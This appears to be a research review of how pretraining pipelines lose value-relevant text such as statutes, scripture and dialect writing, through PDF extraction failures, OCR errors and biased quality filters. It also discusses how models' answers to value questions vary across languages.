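Value-relevant content is text from which a model could learn norms, meaning what a community permits, forbids, respects or argues about. Statutes and court rulings state norms outright, religious works and public-health guidance teach them, and testimony and community debate show people applying or disputing them. The definition includes unjust laws, since a model can also learn from them what people have required of each other.

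Governments publish much of this material as PDFs. In *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026) collected ordinances on matters such as zoning, housing and noise from 9,239 American cities and counties. Existing machine-readable collections had largely left these out. Private companies host many of the ordinances on websites designed for reading in a browser. Some of these sites generate a PDF on request and resist automated downloads, so a general crawler would miss many ordinances before extraction began.

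File size is another obstacle, because the files average 8.7 megabytes (about 80 gigabytes in total) and Common Crawl now cuts files off at 5 MiB. Foppiano cut 1.8 million PDFs at the older limit of 1 MiB and could recover little of the lost text from the fragments. One of the two parsers in that test opened nearly all the damaged files, so a builder who counted successfully opened files would have seen almost no problem.

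Cost is a weak reason to leave the ordinances out. Peskoff and colleagues used a small vision-language model to read about 7 million pages at roughly $0.30 per thousand, or about $2,100 in total.

In India, PDFs hold a larger share of the available text. They supply 27% of the non-English tokens in the part of *IndicLLMSuite* that people helped to check, but 4% of the English tokens. For Sanskrit, PDFs supplied 1,275 million tokens and websites 54 million. The PDFs include 30,964 documents from the national parliament and state assemblies, and religious works from the Internet Archive. These proportions depend partly on where the *IndicLLMSuite* team looked for text.

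The team's cleaning rules may have removed some of this material again. To get rid of indexes and lists, the team discarded pages where text covered little of the width. It also discarded pages with tables or forms. Much Sanskrit religious literature is in verse, which printers set in short lines, so the width rule may have removed some of it.

Many laws exist only as scans. *From Norms to Indicators (N2I-RAG)* (2026) notes that conventional OCR often fails on low-quality scans with stamps and signatures, notably in developing countries. Its system uses a vision-language model that also "generates missing text". This is risky for statutes because an invented clause may look just like a real one.

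For *SinhaLegal* (2026), a collection of Sri Lankan legislation, the team had to type in the words that OCR couldn't identify, which took longer than any other correction. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) describes a simpler method for the Greek Government Gazette, where software skips scanned pages that yield too few characters.

A researcher who knows a document's length may notice that extraction has lost text. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026), a study of party manifestos for the 2024 European elections, reports that one scanned manifesto yielded far fewer sentences than its length suggested. But nobody compares the extracted text with the expected length for every document in a corpus of a billion files.

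### How accurately parsers extract European law

The closest thing to a measurement of extraction loss on legal text is *LEMUR*, by Baba Ahmadi, Strich and colleagues (2026). They converted 24,953 PDFs of European Union environmental law with olmOCR and compared each with the official HTML version. The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of word counts:

score = Σ hᵢpᵢ / (√Σhᵢ² × √Σpᵢ²)

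hᵢ and pᵢ are the number of times word i occurs in the HTML text and the PDF text. The average across languages was about 0.94. English scored 0.97, Greek 0.91 and Maltese 0.80.

Script and language size explain little of this variation. Bulgarian scored 0.97 despite being written in Cyrillic, while Maltese uses Latin letters. Irish, a small language like Maltese, scored 0.96. *LV-ROVER-MLT* (2026), which describes a Maltese OCR system, suggests one cause. The character maps in European Union PDFs are unreliable for Maltese letters with diacritics, such as ħ and ġ. The first version of olmOCR received text from the PDF's text layer along with the page image, so faulty character codes in that layer may have caused its errors in Maltese.

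A high score doesn't guarantee that the law was extracted correctly. "The polluter shall pay the State" and "The State shall pay the polluter" contain the same words, so that pair scores exactly 1. A document of several thousand words that loses a single "not" would score above 0.999. The reference text is also imperfect, because the official HTML sometimes contains incorrectly converted tables.

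Teams can recover legal text on a large scale when they set out to. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports that dots.ocr, running on 100 machines, produced 15.9 billion tokens from Turkish legal and academic archives. In the United States, Harvard's law library and its partners scanned more than 40 million pages of court decisions, covering 6.7 million cases, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025). The OCR of these pages introduced errors, which later processing was meant to correct.

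No study appears to have measured how much value-relevant text a pretraining corpus loses in extraction. Baba Ahmadi and colleagues started with a known list of laws to get text for a search system, so their scores don't show how many laws reach a general corpus. Public-health guidance, testimony and community debate have no comparable scores.

### Whose pages the filters remove

Researchers have studied the filters applied after extraction much more closely than extraction itself. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4's blocklist, which deleted any page containing a listed "bad" word. They sorted 100,000 deleted pages into 50 topic groups. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law and politics.

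The blocklist also deleted long pages disproportionately. It removed about 30 million pages and 42 billion tokens, an average of 1,400 tokens per page, while the pages it kept averaged about 430. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so the blocklist was presumably more likely to remove court rulings and medical guidance than short posts.

Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a classifier. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages classified as African American English and 6% of those classified as White-aligned English. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues used the same kind of classifier on 12 corpora and had native speakers check samples from C4. The speakers found features of African American English in 45% of the texts with the lowest classifier confidence, but in only 23% of those with the highest. Many of the others were lists of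 search terms or artists' names. The 42% is therefore rough, although Deas and colleagues also found that most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep mainstream White English.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used "about" pages to learn who had made 10.3 million websites, then ran ten filters on a page from each site. All the pages had already passed a loose test for English. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained names of people and places that the software took for another language, and others were partly in another language, like the English page from Phnom Penh with its Khmer sentence.

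The filters favoured some kinds of value-relevant site. A widely used set of rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 19% of pages from sites about law, a smaller share than for almost any other topic, compared with 47% from sites about women's fashion. Several language filters favoured religious sites. But many of these legal and religious sites probably belong to law firms and congregations, so the results are weak evidence of how the filters treat statutes or scripture.

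Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how often seven filters removed text that mentions particular groups of people, and concluded that the filters affect women most. Their figures support this for a list of sexual words, which removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. But a quality filter based on pages that Reddit users had recommended removed 33% of mentions of Western women and 45% of mentions of Western men. This filter affects the final balance more because it removes far more text.

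Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The list of sexual words flagged 77% of the sentences in this set that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two linguistics students judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The sample was chosen to include many cases on which the systems disagreed, so the filters' error rate on ordinary web text may be lower.

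None of these percentages applies to extractors. The filters respond to particular words or to a page's resemblance to approved text, while extractors respond mainly to layout, links and length. But jusText also counts stopwords, so it could discard more text in some dialects. African American English, for example, can leave out "is" and "are", as in "he at home". Suppose a 100-word paragraph has 33 stopwords, and the writer omits three of these verbs. The stopword share falls from 33% to 31%, and jusText's label changes from good to near-good, so whether the paragraph is kept now depends on the paragraphs around it. Nobody seems to have tested how often this happens.

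### How answers to value questions vary by language

If a model learned fewer norms from languages whose text extracts badly, its answers to value questions might differ between languages. Studies have found such differences but can't show why they occur.

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration and gender. For each combination of model, language and topic, they asked for ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They trained a simple classifier on the model's passages for and against, then used it to place the neutral ones on a scale between the two sides. If a model's neutral passages on immigration fall in the middle of the scale in English but towards one side in Thai, the language has shifted what the model presents as neutral.

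Systematic variation was only 12% of the total, and most of the rest came from the wording of individual requests. Language and its interactions accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, and the choice of model for 12%.

The pattern was similar across models, including those from different countries. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh with a mean correlation of 0.61. Models that learned from the same web text might well behave like this, whether the text was extracted badly or well. The models also received the same translated prompts. Replacing one word of the prompt with an alternative moved the result by 0.16 on the scale, compared with 0.28 for changing the language, so translation may explain part of the effect. Amayuelas and colleagues couldn't find the source of the pattern because they had no access to the training data.

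Other studies suggest that a model doesn't simply absorb the values of a language's speakers. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that models' moral judgments shift with language but have only sparse and inconsistent links to native speakers' values. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) found that models answered the same dilemma differently across six languages, and that their preferences varied by model. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared Chinese and American models with survey answers from both countries, using questionnaires in both languages, and reports that U.S. values persist in the Chinese models.

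*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) comes closest to linking a model's grasp of local values to the amount of text in a language. The number of websites in a language, on a logarithmic scale, was associated with 44% of the variation in how well GPT-4o reflected local values. The association was weaker than for the earlier GPT-4 Turbo. The number of websites does not measure how much of their text survived extraction.

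Changing the language of a question changes many things, including how much text the model was trained on, who wrote it and how much later training the developers did in that language. To isolate the effect of extraction, researchers would have to train two models on the same pages, extracted in two ways, and ask both the same questions about values. They would also need languages where extraction is poor. None of the 16 languages that Amayuelas and colleagues used has a script as rare online as Khmer or Ethiopic.

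### What fuller extraction would let in

Better extraction also recovers text that people may want to keep out of a model. Tables can list employees' home telephone numbers, and scanned court records and testimony name real people. Dodge and colleagues thought that C4 probably contained personal information and copyrighted text, but left measuring both to future work. Lucy and colleagues point out that some writers would prefer to have their work excluded.

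Existing filters are a weak safeguard. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guardrails, models that screen text for harm, on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. The guardrails judged between 3,921 and 10,800 of them (1.5% to 4.2%) unsafe. Of the sentences that Meta's Llama Guard judged unsafe, 69% were flagged for intellectual property or privacy, which the filters aren't designed to detect. Guardrails also make mistakes, so these are suspected cases.

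The risk of admitting harmful text may be greater in minority languages, because an English word list won't catch abuse written in Khmer. *IndicLLMSuite* compiled its own lists of offensive words for Indian languages. A team that improved Khmer extraction without compiling such a list would recover harmful pages along with useful ones.

Copyright is less of an obstacle for American law. Peskoff and colleagues cite the 2020 Supreme Court decision *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* to support the view that statutes and court decisions are in the public domain. They still plan to restrict about 7,000 of the ordinance documents to researchers who sign an agreement, because future tests of what models know about local law need text that no model has trained on.
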